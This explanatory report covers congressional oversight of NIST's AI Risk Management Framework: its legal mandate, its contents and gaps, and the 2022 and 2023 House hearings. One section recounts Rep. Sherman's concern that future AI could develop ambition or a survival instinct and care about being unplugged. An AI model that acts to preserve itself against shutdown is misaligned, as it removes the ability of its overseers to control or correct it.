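# Oversight of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework by the House Subcommittee on Research and Technology

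## What Congress asked NIST to write, and what NIST produced

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a guidance document on managing the risks of AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, released version 1.0 in January 2023, as Congress had directed two years earlier in the National AI Initiative Act. The framework is voluntary for companies, public bodies and other organizations. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology led the House's work on the Act. Its Subcommittee on Research and Technology, which oversees NIST, questioned the agency about the framework before and after its release.

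NIST does measurement research and helps develop technical standards. It is not a regulator, and cannot license an AI system or fine its maker. A committee that oversees this work is therefore checking the quality and use of advice, not the enforcement of rules. Members call witnesses to hearings and afterwards send them written questions, whose answers go into the hearing record. They also write letters to the agency and draft bills that change its duties and authorize its funding. An authorization sets sums that Congress may later appropriate in a separate decision, often at a lower figure. The U.S. Code also requires NIST's director to keep the full committee and its Senate counterpart "fully and currently informed" of everything the agency does.

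Congress set the task and listed what the framework should contain, and NIST wrote the text and released it on its own authority. The Act does not provide for NIST to submit the framework to a committee or for either chamber to vote on it.

### How the mandate became law

Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the full committee, and Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, its ranking member (the senior Republican), introduced the Act as H.R. 6216 in March 2020. Both argued for it on the grounds of American leadership in AI. In the House Science Committee Republicans' *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Introduce National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*, Johnson added that principles such as safety, fairness and transparency should govern the investment, and Lucas warned that the country would lose a narrow advantage without a national strategy. The framework was a small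 part of their bill, which also created a coordinating committee, an advisory committee and a network of research institutes. The House Science Committee Democrats' one-page summary, *H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, covers the framework in part of one of its eight bullet points.

The text became law as part of the annual defense authorization act. Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, offered an amendment based on H.R. 6216 at the House Armed Services Committee's markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage of AI Initiative* (2020). The Senate's defense bill had no equivalent, and it was unclear for a time whether the provisions would survive negotiations between the two chambers, according to the CRA's *National Artificial Intelligence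 Initiative Act Inches Closer to Passage* (2020). The provisions survived, and the House took up the agreed text on 8 December 2020 (Congressional Record, 2020). President Trump then vetoed the act. Congress overrode the veto by 322 to 87 in the House on 28 December and 81 to 13 in the Senate on 1 January 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021).

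The U.S. Code confirms that the Act was enacted on 1 January 2021. Other sources differ, partly because the Act's short title ends in "of 2020". Lucas's statement after a House vote in December 2020 is headed *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Enacted* (House Science Committee Republicans, 2020). NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* gives 1 January 2021 in one place and 1 January 2020 in another. The date matters a little because NIST's deadline ran from the day of enactment.

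### The mandate, clause by clause

Section 5301 of the Act added a new section on AI standards to NIST's governing statute, at 15 U.S.C. 278h-1. Most of the new section concerns NIST's wider AI work. For instance, NIST must take part in developing AI standards, and it had one year to write guidance on sharing data and documenting datasets. Subsection (c) covers the framework.

Its first sentence requires the director, within two years of enactment, to "work to develop, and periodically update" a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The director must do this with public and private organizations, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. "Voluntary" means that users have no duty to apply the framework, although NIST was required to write it.

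Six requirements for the contents follow:

1. The framework must identify and provide standards, guidelines, best practices and methods for developing trustworthy AI systems, assessing their trustworthiness and mitigating their risks.
2. It must establish common definitions and characterizations for twelve named aspects of trustworthiness, and for other properties common to all sectors. The twelve are explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, validation, verification and interpretability.
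3. It must provide case studies of its own implementation.
4. It must align with international standards, "as appropriate".
5. It must incorporate voluntary consensus standards (technical standards that interested parties agree among themselves) and industry best practices.
6. It must not require anyone to use a specific information or communications technology product or service.

Several of these clauses are looser than the ones Johnson and Lucas first wrote. As introduced in March 2020, H.R. 6216 required "sector-specific" case studies and alignment with consensus standards, including international ones, "to the fullest extent possible". It also required "guidance and implementation steps" and definitions for "levels" of trustworthiness as well as aspects of it, which might have pushed NIST toward some kind of grading. Congress dropped all the quoted wording before the bill became law.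 It also widened the mandate to cover developing trustworthy systems as well as assessing them.

Section 5302 of the law, reproduced in AGORA's unofficial copy, *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), required NIST's director to seek input from universities, companies, civil society groups and experts in social science, ethics and law, and to allow public comment as appropriate. Congress also authorized $64 million for fiscal year 2021, rising each year to $93.7 million for 2025. This authorization, about $391 million over five years, covered all the AI work in its section of the law, with no separate sum for the framework.

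### Eighteen months of drafting

NIST began the work on 29 July 2021 with a request for information, a formal notice inviting public comment. In the announcement, NIST described the planned document as a response to Congress's direction (NIST 2021). It later extended the comment deadline to 15 September. NIST held a first workshop in October and published a concept paper in December. It aimed to release version 1.0 in early 2023 (NIST 2021).

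NIST's running timeline, *AI RMF Development* (2021), gives the dates of the later stages. NIST took comments on a first draft in writing and at a second workshop, on 29 to 31 March 2022, and used them to prepare a second draft. ExecutiveGov reported that the agency sought comments at the same time on a draft Playbook, a companion that suggests actions for each part of the framework. Participants at a third workshop discussed the second draft on 18 and 19 October 2022, a few weeks after NIST's Elham Tabassi testified about the project to the subcommittee. On release day, NIST counted about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts from more than 240 organizations.

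NIST released version 1.0 of the framework on 26 January 2023 and the first complete Playbook on 30 March. The two years from enactment ended on 1 January, so on a strict reading NIST was 25 days late. But Congress wrote that the director "shall work to develop" a framework in that time, which arguably required NIST to work on the framework by then, not to finish it.

### What version 1.0 contains

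NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has two parts, one on how to think about risk and trustworthiness and one on what an organization should do about them.

The AI Risk Management Framework defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, so an unlikely but grave failure can deserve as much attention as a frequent minor one. Consequences can be good or bad, and NIST wants organizations to look for both. The framework groups potential harms into those affecting people, organizations and ecosystems. Harms to people include those to individuals, communities and society as a whole. An AI system might threaten someone's civil liberties or leave people with disabilities unable to use a service. Thieves might steal an organization's model or its training data. The computing uses energy and affects the environment.

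NIST acknowledges that much of this is difficult to measure. In version 1.0, it notes a lack of consensus on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, and warns that people can game or oversimplify existing metrics. Laboratory results may not match what happens in use. The company that builds a system and the company that deploys it may judge risk differently, and the builder may not tell the deployer how it tested the system. NIST adds that an unmeasured risk is not necessarily either high or low.

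The framework also does not set a risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organization is ready to bear in pursuit of its goals. Organizations follow whatever laws or sector rules apply to them, and where none exist they define a reasonable tolerance themselves. The framework comes closest to setting a limit in a passage on unacceptable risk, which advises organizations to safely halt both the development and use of a system that is already doing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk until they have the risks under control. Each organization decides whether its own case fits that description.

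The first part then describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

| Characteristic | What NIST means by it |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Objective evidence confirms that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it performs without failure for a given time under given conditions. |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. |
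| Secure and resilient | The system has protection against unauthorized access and use, and it withstands unexpected events or degrades gracefully. |
| Accountable and transparent | People who interact with the system can get information about it and its outputs, suited to their role. Accountability depends on this. |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached a decision (explainability), and why, and what the output means for them (interpretability). |
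| Privacy-enhanced | Anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal information guide the system's design and use. |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organization deals with discrimination and with three kinds of bias: systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive. |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. The characteristics can conflict. When data are sparse, for example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which affects how fairly it treats people. NIST asks organizations to settle such conflicts openly and in context, and does not rank the competing values for them.

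The second part, the Core, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST divides them into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each worded as an outcome an organization has achieved. Govern covers policies, training and lines of responsibility, and applies to the other three functions. Map establishes what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and manage covers the decisions that follow, including whether to go ahead with the system.

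Suppose a company buys software that ranks job applicants. Under the framework's govern function, executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about the software's risks. Under map, the company documents the software's knowledge limits and how staff will use and oversee its rankings. Under measure, it evaluates the software for fairness and bias and documents the results. Under manage, it sets up a way to override or deactivate the software if its results are inconsistent with the intended use, and assigns people responsibility for doing so.

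The fairness outcome in this example does not specify how much bias is too much. The safety outcome requires that the remaining risk not exceed the organization's tolerance, but the organization sets that tolerance itself under the map function. Two companies could therefore follow the whole framework in good faith and reach opposite decisions about the same product. They could also follow only part of it, because NIST lets users select among the categories and says that the actions are not a checklist.

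An organization or sector can adapt the Core by writing a profile, a version of the guidance for one use, such as hiring or fair housing. It can also write one profile of its current practice and another of its target, then use the gaps between them to plan its work. Version 1.0 includes no finished profiles and prescribes no template.

### The text against the statute

Version 1.0 follows Congress's instructions most closely in defining terms. It defines or at least describes ten of the twelve aspects that Congress named, but does not separately define ethics or verification. Many of the definitions come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which partly satisfies the clause on consensus standards. The framework also complies with the ban on prescribing products, because it describes outcomes without specifying how to achieve them.

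NIST had begun work on international alignment. According to its launch notice, it released the framework with two crosswalks, documents that match the framework's parts to those of other standards and policies. NIST's roadmap, issued the same day, listed further alignment as its first priority. Some of the ISO standards on the roadmap's list were still drafts or proposals, so the phrase "as appropriate" probably allows for the incomplete alignment.

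Whether NIST met the requirement for assessment methods is less clear. A lender reading version 1.0 would learn to evaluate its model for bias, but not which test to run or what result should cause concern. The Playbook suggests further actions, but the roadmap still listed benchmarks, testbeds and standardized methods for evaluating AI systems as future work.

The clearest omission from version 1.0 is case studies, which Congress wrote that the framework "shall" provide. The roadmap lists them, alongside profiles, as something to develop. NIST had a practical excuse, since few organizations could have had much experience with a framework it was only then releasing, though some might have tried the drafts. The statute sets no consequence for the omission, so it was up to Congress to ask when the case studies would come.

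In Version 1.0, NIST also left evaluations of the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure actual improvements in AI systems, to future activities. Section 5301 did not require such evaluations, but their absence limits oversight, because members would have had no agreed measure of whether the guidance had made any AI system safer. To meet its duty to update the framework, NIST promised regular reviews, including a formal one involving the AI community no later than 2028, and it has since begun a revision (NIST's *Executive Summary*, 2023).

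Lucas, who had become chairman of the full committee that month, mentioned none of these gaps in his recorded message for the launch event. In the published script, *Lucas Congratulates NIST on Launch of AI Risk Management Framework* (House Science Committee, 2023), he called the framework one of the Act's "central pillars" and credited its usefulness to NIST's "transparent, bottom-up approach". He expected it to reduce the risks of AI and make the United States more competitive. He said American leadership in trustworthy AI mattered for the economy and for "setting the rules of the road" for the technology. He thanked NIST for "continuing to be industry's laboratory" and said he looked forward to seeing how organizations would adopt the voluntary practices.

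## The September 2022 hearing on trustworthy AI

The subcommittee held a hearing called "Trustworthy AI: Managing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence" on 29 September 2022, four months before Lucas recorded his launch message. Members had a chance to question NIST while it could still change the framework. Public comments on the second draft were due the same day, according to FedScoop (2022), a news site that covers government technology.

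Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Randy Feenstra, an Iowa Republican, was its ranking member. The transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Trustworthy AI* (2023), shows eleven members asking questions over just under two hours. Four of them were not on the subcommittee's roster. Lucas attended as ranking member of the full committee, and the other three were Democrats on that committee: Don Beyer of Virginia, and Jerry McNerney and Brad Sherman of California. McNerney presided for a few minutes while Stevens was away.

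The committee had prepared members with a charter, a briefing paper that sets out a hearing's purpose and background. The charter, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Trustworthy AI* (2022), lists four questions:

1. What risks can arise from developing and deploying AI systems, and how can harmful biases arise in them?
2. What are universities, companies and the government doing to develop, test and responsibly deploy trustworthy AI?
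3. How should the United States encourage more organizations to think critically about these risks, including at the earliest stages of development?
4. Where should the federal government focus its efforts to promote trustworthy AI across the economy?

None of these questions mentions NIST's framework, which the committee said the hearing would "also explore". Members asked about a wide range of subjects, including ethics courses for programmers, facial recognition on police cameras, and whether the public would be better off knowing statistics or calculus. With five minutes per member in each round, most exchanges about the framework were short.

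Four witnesses testified. Elham Tabassi had worked at NIST since 1999 and led its program on trustworthy and responsible AI. Charles Isbell, dean of computing at Georgia Tech, studied AI agents that interact with people and with each other. Jordan Crenshaw was vice president of the technology center at the US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for business. Navrina Singh had founded Credo AI, a startup selling software that helps companies assess and govern their AI systems, so she had a commercial interest in more companies doing so. No witness came from a consumer, labor or civil rights group, although much of the discussion was about people whom biased systems might harm.

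### What NIST had finished and what remained

Tabassi said NIST was on track to publish version 1.0 of the framework in January 2023. In her written testimony, *Trustworthy AI*, Tabassi (2022) reported that the agency had completed a concept paper, two drafts of the framework and a draft of the Playbook. A NIST spokesperson had told FedScoop that the Playbook so far included guidance for only two of the framework's four functions, which are govern, map, measure and manage.

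The second draft listed the same seven characteristics of trustworthy AI that NIST would publish in January 2023, so members were asking about definitions that NIST had largely settled.

The measurement work was much less complete. Tabassi wrote that each characteristic needed its own measurements and evaluations, and that NIST's efforts were "only a small portion of the research that will be required" to test trustworthy AI. To test security, NIST was building Dioptra, a testbed in which researchers can swap datasets, models, attacks and defenses. It was also just starting a project on bias in credit decisions, and might later study hiring and school admissions. Tabassi wrote that existing efforts to address bias focused on computational causes, such as unrepresentative data, and overlooked the people and institutions using the systems.

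Four months before releasing the framework, NIST in effect told Congress that it would come out before many of the methods needed to apply it. No member asked Tabassi for a schedule. Stevens came closest to following up when she asked whether the work had revealed areas where standards were underdeveloped. Tabassi replied that some existing software standards would carry over to AI but that issues such as bias and explainability needed new ones.

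### Defining trustworthiness and fairness

Lucas asked Tabassi how NIST had arrived at its definition of trustworthiness and whether that definition would also help measure fairness. She said many definitions existed, and NIST had used workshops, public comments and listening sessions to "converge to the extent possible". She said fairness was one aspect of trustworthiness and was complicated because it can depend on a society's values and change with context.

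Her account of the process was reasonable, but it did not explain how NIST chose between competing definitions or whether the framework would help anyone measure fairness. Lucas did not press her on either point. He then asked Singh how the framework reflected her view that no single definition of fairness fits every use.

Singh's spoken answer was general, but her written testimony, *Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh* (2022), distinguished two ways to measure bias. These were parity of outcomes, which means that a system gives a benefit to different groups at the same rate, and parity of performance, which means that it works equally well for each group. She wanted parity of outcomes for a system that predicts who will repay a loan, arguing that it would be unfair if the system judged Black women creditworthy much less often than white men. She wanted parity of performance for a system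 that looks for cancer in scans.

Equal performance and equal outcomes can conflict. Suppose a hospital screens equal numbers of women and men for breast cancer, and 100 of the women and 10 of the men have it. A tool that finds 90% of the cancers in each group, with no false alarms, will flag 90 women and 9 men. It performs equally well for both groups but flags ten times as many women. To equalize the outcomes, its designers would have to make it miss 81 more of the women's cancers or wrongly flag 81 healthy men, and neither result would seem fairer.

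Even after choosing performance, an assessor has to decide which errors matter most. Singh suggested comparing false negatives for cancer screening, because telling a sick person that they are healthy can be fatal. For a phone that unlocks by recognizing its owner's face, false positives may matter more, because each one lets a stranger unlock it. Since the most important error depends on the use, NIST has good reason not to write one fairness test for every sector. This variation also gives a company some room to pick the measure that makes its product look best, which is partly why Singh wanted companies to disclose how their systems behave.

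Isbell described a problem that neither kind of parity would solve. Most states use automated risk assessments somewhere in their criminal justice systems, often to predict whether a person will commit another crime. But the data record arrests and convictions, not crimes, so a tool could predict arrests equally well for every group and still be wrong about who reoffends. Isbell explained in his written testimony that people from heavily policed areas are more likely to be arrested again, which can lead to more policing of the same areas.

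Isbell's main remedy was transparency. He wanted developers to make available the kind of data they use, and each system's output to come with reasons, so that outside experts could find such mistakes. He acknowledged that researchers had shown more transparent systems to be easier to hack, and that trade secrets would be easier to copy. Jake LaTurner, a Kansas Republican, asked what could be done about hackers. Isbell pointed to research on differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what anyone can learn about a single person from a system trained on many people's data. He said companies had not deployed much of this work, mainly because they had little incentive to.

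### The cancer-screening example

Feenstra mentioned that the University of Iowa was using AI to improve cancer screening, and asked Tabassi how the framework would apply across different sectors. Tabassi used a screening tool as an example and went through the questions it would raise.

The table matches Tabassi's questions to the framework's functions. The matching and the suggested actions are only an illustration. Tabassi did not sort her questions this way, and several could fall under more than one function.

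| Tabassi's question | Closest function | What a hospital might do |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool accurate? | Measure | Test it on scans from patients like its own. |
| How does that accuracy weigh against the tool's risks and impact? | Map | Write down what a missed cancer or a false alarm would cost a patient. |
| Does it put some demographic groups at a disadvantage? | Measure | Compare its error rates across groups. |
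| Is it secure and resilient, or brittle? | Measure | See how it copes with poor images and deliberate attacks. |
| Does it protect the privacy of the people in its training data? | Measure | Check whether an outsider could recover their data from the model. |
| Can it explain a finding to a physician, a technician and a patient? | Map | Identify who will receive the result and what each of them needs to know. |

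Accuracy is the first question, but the later ones can change how a hospital interprets it. In its charter, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology gave the example of a diagnostic tool that learned from X-rays of younger patients and may do badly on older ones. Such a tool could be accurate on average and still be the wrong choice for a hospital with many elderly patients. Tabassi similarly wrote that accuracy alone cannot settle whether to deploy a system, and that the tolerance for error falls as the possible harm grows.

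Tabassi said that news of a possible cancer is "a very serious message" and that a physician, a technician and a patient each need a different explanation of it. The physician might want to see which part of the scan led to the result, while the technician might need to know whether the image was good enough to use. The patient would probably want to know how likely the finding is to be wrong and what happens next. In version 1.0, NIST likewise recommended tailoring descriptions of how a system works to the user's role, knowledge and skill.

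Four of the six questions fall mainly under the framework's measure function, where Tabassi said most of the research was still to come. None falls mainly under govern, though a hospital would also have to decide who is responsible when the tool misses a tumor and, under manage, whether to use the tool at all. Tabassi said the framework would offer a shared vocabulary for such questions and "a measurable process, metrics and methodology". NIST delivered the vocabulary and the process in January 2023 but left most of the metrics for later.

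### Artists, China and the pace of AI

Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat who also worked on intellectual property on the Judiciary Committee, was the first to raise the effect of image generators on artists. The generators were learning from artists' work and then competing with them in their own styles, and no one had consulted or paid the artists. Ross asked whether NIST was aware of the problem and what could be done about it. Tabassi said that NIST had already received comments about it, called it serious, and promised to include it in discussions of future drafts. Tabassi did not suggest a remedy, and NIST had little ability to offer one because it is not a regulator.

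Two Republicans asked about China. Jim Baird of Indiana wanted to know whether China or any US ally had developed a similar tool, and how NIST shared its findings with allies. Tabassi answered the last part, saying that foreign partners had commented on the framework and attended its workshops, and that NIST also met them in international forums such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. When Anthony Gonzalez of Ohio asked about China again, Tabassi said that it had published an ambitious AI plan in 2017 but that she knew of nothing there like the framework, and added that she would not know about purely domestic work. She did not name any other country's equivalent, though the charter, which briefed members for the hearing, said that Singapore had introduced a governance framework for AI in 2019 and later turned it into a practical toolkit for companies.

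Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, asked whether the whole discussion was "converging". He thought the complexity of AI's behavior was growing much faster than anyone's ability to categorize and regulate it. A simple program that calculates credit scores from a fixed dataset has an enormous but limited range of behavior. An agent that learns from other intelligent agents has a far larger range, and Foster did not see how anybody could explain what it might do in a given situation.

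"The short answer is no," Isbell replied. "The problems that we're talking about are exponential. All of our solutions are linear." He compared the task to understanding or regulating human behavior, which is also unfinished, but said people could still make progress. Singh was more hopeful and saw the beginnings of agreement on how to choose measures for particular uses.

The two answers are compatible, since experts can agree on how to test a loan model while developers build agents that no one knows how to test. If Foster and Isbell were right, a framework that NIST reviews every few years will tend to fall behind, however good each version is. NIST conceded part of this in version 1.0, noting that a risk management framework might not yet be readily applicable where people cannot work out how much risk is tolerable.

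McNerney asked about the risk that small changes in an AI system's input might cause large changes in its output. Isbell said this was true of some systems but not others. He was more concerned that researchers did not understand how developers' choices in building a system affect its results, a question he called "largely unexplored".

### Sherman's question about ambitious machines

Sherman put into the record an article he had written 22 years earlier on engineered intelligence as a successor species. He compared the arrival of a new level of intelligence to the meeting of modern humans and Neanderthals, which "did not work out well for Neanderthal". He was worried about general intelligence, self-awareness, and what he called ambition or survival instinct. He said that even the dumbest worm seems to care if someone tries to kill it, whereas the smartest computers so far did not care about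 being unplugged. He asked whether anyone was researching how to get useful computers without these properties, or how to monitor for them.

Tabassi said it was hard to know when or if general AI would arrive, and that this uncertainty was one reason to work on foundational principles now. She was not aware of any such research at NIST or elsewhere. Isbell said people in the field discussed these questions all the time, but he knew of no large research effort to prevent general intelligence, partly because nobody knew how to achieve it. He said research on self-awareness and survival instinct was framed in simpler terms, about preventing harm. Crenshaw and Singh did not answer. Sherman concluded that everyone would concentrate on the next decade and that nobody seemed worried about the second half of the century.

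The witnesses' answers were consistent with the hearing charter, the briefing from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. The committee described every AI application then in use as narrow, meaning designed for a very specific set of tasks, and judged that systems were "likely decades away" from general intelligence. It defined general AI as a system with generalized human cognitive abilities that could solve unfamiliar and complex problems. Its passage on misspecification, in which a system's behavior does not match its designer's intentions, came closest to Sherman's concern. The example was a YouTube algorithm that was designed to keep people watching but steered some of them to extremist videos.

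Sherman had expected the problem after 2050 and complained that everyone was concentrating on an earlier decade. By late 2026, some forecasters thought general AI could arrive within a few years, in that decade.

### What NIST was pressed to do, and what changed

The requests to NIST were mild. Ross wanted it to consider artists. Singh said that it had "a little bit more work" to do on different applications and contexts, and Tabassi agreed that there was a lot to do. Isbell wrote that the framework would need to incorporate his technical questions, including how to secure transparent systems and what to do when data leave out whole groups of people. Crenshaw (2022), in *Testimony of Jordan Crenshaw*, asked the government to do more to reach small and medium-sized businesses, which usually lack the time and resources to look for such guidance. Stevens ended the hearing by promising to visit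 NIST and discuss how it was bringing these concerns together, but she set no deadline and asked for no report.

Some of these subjects appear in version 1.0. On Ross's point, NIST wrote that training data may be subject to copyright and should follow applicable intellectual property law. One outcome under the framework's "govern" function is for organizations to have policies on third-party risks, including the risk of infringing someone else's intellectual property. The hearing may have influenced this language, but NIST had received comments on the subject before Ross spoke, so her question was at most one influence among several. The language offers artists little, because developers can meet the recommendation by following the law, and NIST does not ask them to consult or pay artists where the law doesn't require it.

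NIST addressed Crenshaw's concern in one sentence, acknowledging that small and medium-sized organizations may face different challenges from large ones, but did not say what those challenges are or offer a simpler version of the framework. It also renamed one characteristic of trustworthy AI. In September, Tabassi had described trustworthy AI as fair, with "bias" managed. By January, "bias" had become "harmful bias", a phrase that Stevens and the committee had both used. The committee had also pointed out in its charter that not all bias is harmful. However, nobody at the hearing asked for the change, and public comments could explain it just as easily.

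Sherman's question had the least visible effect on the framework. NIST recommended being able to shut down systems that deviate from their intended function, but its second draft already contained nearly the same advice, which the committee had quoted in the hearing charter about a week before he spoke. The main change in version 1.0 was the addition of human intervention as another option. NIST did not discuss how to detect or prevent a survival instinct.

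Tabassi had told Lucas that NIST was calling for outside contributions on particular uses. These could have supplied the case studies that the Act required and version 1.0 lacked, but no member at the hearing asked her how many NIST had received or whether they would be ready by January.

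## Voluntary standards or regulation: the arguments before the subcommittee

At the September 2022 hearing, members also disagreed about the purpose of NIST's framework. Some thought a voluntary framework was the right way to deal with AI, at least for a while. Others expected it to prepare the way for rules that Congress would eventually have to write. Nobody proposed making companies follow the framework immediately, so members mostly argued about how long to wait and what to do in the meantime.

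### Would companies use it without incentives?

Lucas asked Crenshaw, the Chamber of Commerce's witness, whether US companies would widely adopt a voluntary framework or would need incentives. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's transcript, Crenshaw called the draft promising and expected support for it because so many interested parties had contributed. He reserved judgment on the final text and did not address incentives. Tabassi said use would depend on the framework's value to organizations and on whether they knew it existed.

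Companies that attended NIST's workshops could object to anything unworkable, and their staff already knew the framework's vocabulary, so it is reasonable to expect some of them to use it. But that is little evidence that other organizations will. Far more organizations build or buy AI systems than commented on the drafts, and the companies least interested in managing risk were probably the least likely to attend.

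Gonzalez made the fullest case for the voluntary approach. He contrasted countries where the government directs standard-setting with the United States, where industry leads it. He argued that the American system encourages competition, ensures transparency and uses consensus to reach the best outcomes. Crenshaw agreed, and added that voluntary standards can adapt as the technology develops. He also wanted more Americans on international standards bodies, which he said competitors were trying to "pack".

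Gonzalez's argument is mainly about who should write a standard, which is a separate question from whether anyone has to follow it. US states, for instance, require electricians to follow the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes. One could accept everything Gonzalez said about industry's expertise and still want Congress to make some standards compulsory.

### How long to wait

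McNerney asked Crenshaw whether the Chamber, and presumably many US businesses, would support an AI regulatory law. Crenshaw said that prescriptive regulation was premature given the state of the technology, and that NIST's process should "work itself out first". He made an exception for consumer privacy, where the Chamber wanted a national standard, though he had warned in his opening statement that limits on collecting sensitive data could get in the way of building trustworthy AI.

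The argument for waiting was sensible, since a rule that set a maximum level of bias would have needed an agreed way to measure it, and NIST had just told the same members that most of the measurement research was still to come. But Crenshaw did not say what would show that the process was complete. Congress had told NIST to keep updating the framework, so there would always be another version to wait for.

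Beyer said he had heard the warnings about overregulating too early, then asked Tabassi, "is it not naive to think that we can make this voluntary indefinitely"? He suggested that businesses would at some point need clarity about what the country demanded of them.

Tabassi replied that organizations would use the framework if it was valuable to them, and that helping to write it would give them a stake in it. She added that NIST is not a regulator and that everything it puts out is voluntary. "We know that," Beyer said, and predicted that the matter would come back to Congress because of the dangers. He had asked about the country's policy, which a NIST official could not decide.

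### The case for mandatory disclosure

Singh's proposal fell between voluntary guidance and rules on how AI systems must perform. She said the companies she worked with saw that reports on their systems' behavior could win customers' trust, but were holding them back because they did not know how competitors would compare. A company that publishes its error rates while its rivals publish nothing looks worse, even if its product is better.

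She therefore wanted the government to write standards that would "mandate disclosures" and make comparison possible. Feenstra, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had asked what might make companies want to build in safety and security, and he called her proposal "a great thought". But he seems to have taken it partly as a proposal for shared data that everybody could use, so his reply is only weak evidence that he supported a mandate.

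Singh also told Stevens that companies trying to regulate themselves did not know what good practice looked like. The framework could help with that, but it could do much less about companies' reluctance to publish first, because voluntary guidance does not oblige their competitors to publish anything.

Isbell took a similar view of incentives. He told LaTurner that companies had deployed little of the research on protecting privacy, and that this would change if the market or policy required such protection before their systems could be used. He also told Ross that the legal system would have to provide a remedy for people whose data had been misused, because one would not come naturally from industry or universities.

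McNerney asked how concern for ethics could become part of the corporate mindset, and said he did not think Congress could regulate this. Crenshaw suggested involving senior executives, and gave the example of the Cleveland Clinic, which had brought on an ethicist as it began using AI to treat patients.

### The joint hearing of October 2023

Republicans won control of the House in November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT later that month. The subcommittee returned to the subject on 18 October 2023, nine months after NIST released version 1.0, in a joint hearing with the Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight. The House Science Committee's *Joint Oversight & Investigations and Research & Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2023) names the chairs as Jay Obernolte of California for Investigations and Oversight and Mike Collins of Georgia for Research and Technology, both Republicans.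 Stevens was now the ranking member on Collins's subcommittee.

The hearing's charter, the House Science Committee's *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023), lists eight questions, including what role the federal government should play in overseeing AI systems. The 2022 charter had no question about oversight. The new charter also repeats Gonzalez's defense of industry-led standards almost word for word, although he had left Congress by then.

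Tabassi, in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, described what NIST had done since January. In March it opened an online resource center with a glossary and a collection of measurement methods. In June it launched a public working group on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). The group's roughly 1,000 members were helping NIST write a generative AI profile, which adapts the framework's guidance to these systems, and guidelines on testing models before deployment, tracing where digital content came from, disclosing incidents, and governance. But she described NIST's measurement work as a small portion of what trustworthy AI would require.

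The other three witnesses wanted different things from Congress. Michael Kratsios, US chief technology officer under President Trump, was now managing director of Scale AI, which tests large language models for their developers. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, Kratsios (2023) asked policymakers to carry out existing law before adding to it. He cited a Stanford study that found agencies had implemented fewer than 40% of 45 legal requirements on federal AI policy. He said any new rules should vary by sector and risk, with much stricter testing for a medical diagnostic tool than for a program that recommends films. His company would presumably gain from more testing, but the distinction is reasonable.

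The Stanford figure also illustrates a problem for supporters of regulation, because legal requirements achieve little if nobody enforces them. The government had failed to carry out most of its own binding instructions, including an overdue duty to publish guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the strongest case for new law. She argued in *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* (2023) that people should always know when they are looking at synthetic media and when an automated system has helped make a decision about them. She also wanted developers to disclose their training data and their systems' performance. She said it should be clear which person or company is accountable when an output causes harm, and that the people affected should have some recourse. She also asked for national funding of social science and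 humanities research on technology's effects.

She demanded recourse for people whom the framework does not directly protect. A bank that follows the framework makes someone inside the bank responsible for its lending model, and the framework encourages the bank to collect outside feedback. Neither step gives a rejected applicant a right to an explanation or an appeal. NIST could not create such rights, though they can come from other laws.

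Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, asked for federal research funding. In *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, Watney (2023) named four priorities: understanding how models reach their outputs, defensive cybersecurity, better benchmarks, and ways to train models without exposing private data. He argued that companies underinvest in this work and tend to publicize the benchmarks that make their models look best. "Governance is downstream of technological feasibility," he wrote, meaning that the standards a government can set depend on what engineers can achieve.

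Watney's principle applies to some rules more than others. Limiting bias in a hiring tool requires a way to measure bias, and audits, according to the charter, also need agreed standards first. But telling applicants that software ranked them requires no research. Missing measurements are therefore a good reason for Congress to delay performance rules, but not to delay the simplest of the disclosures that Bender requested.

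### How the parties' positions had moved

In *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas*, Lucas (2023) warned that "rushing to regulate" could harm innovation and American leadership. He called the European Union's approach particularly prescriptive. He also criticized the Senate for holding confidential meetings with large technology companies, and the White House for issuing reports and executive orders "somewhat haphazardly" when it could have built on NIST's framework. He said he was not arguing against all regulation, but he wanted any new requirements to go through an open and methodical process.

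Democrats were more willing to say that rules would come. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who had succeeded Johnson as the party's leader on the full committee, wrote in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023) that she believed regulation "will be necessary", though it had to leave room for innovation. She suspected that regulation should follow the framework in treating each use in its own context. She also mentioned that requiring risk management for AI systems that federal agencies and contractors adopt could create demand for it without regulating the whole market. She added that this would require mature standards and a workforce able to apply them.

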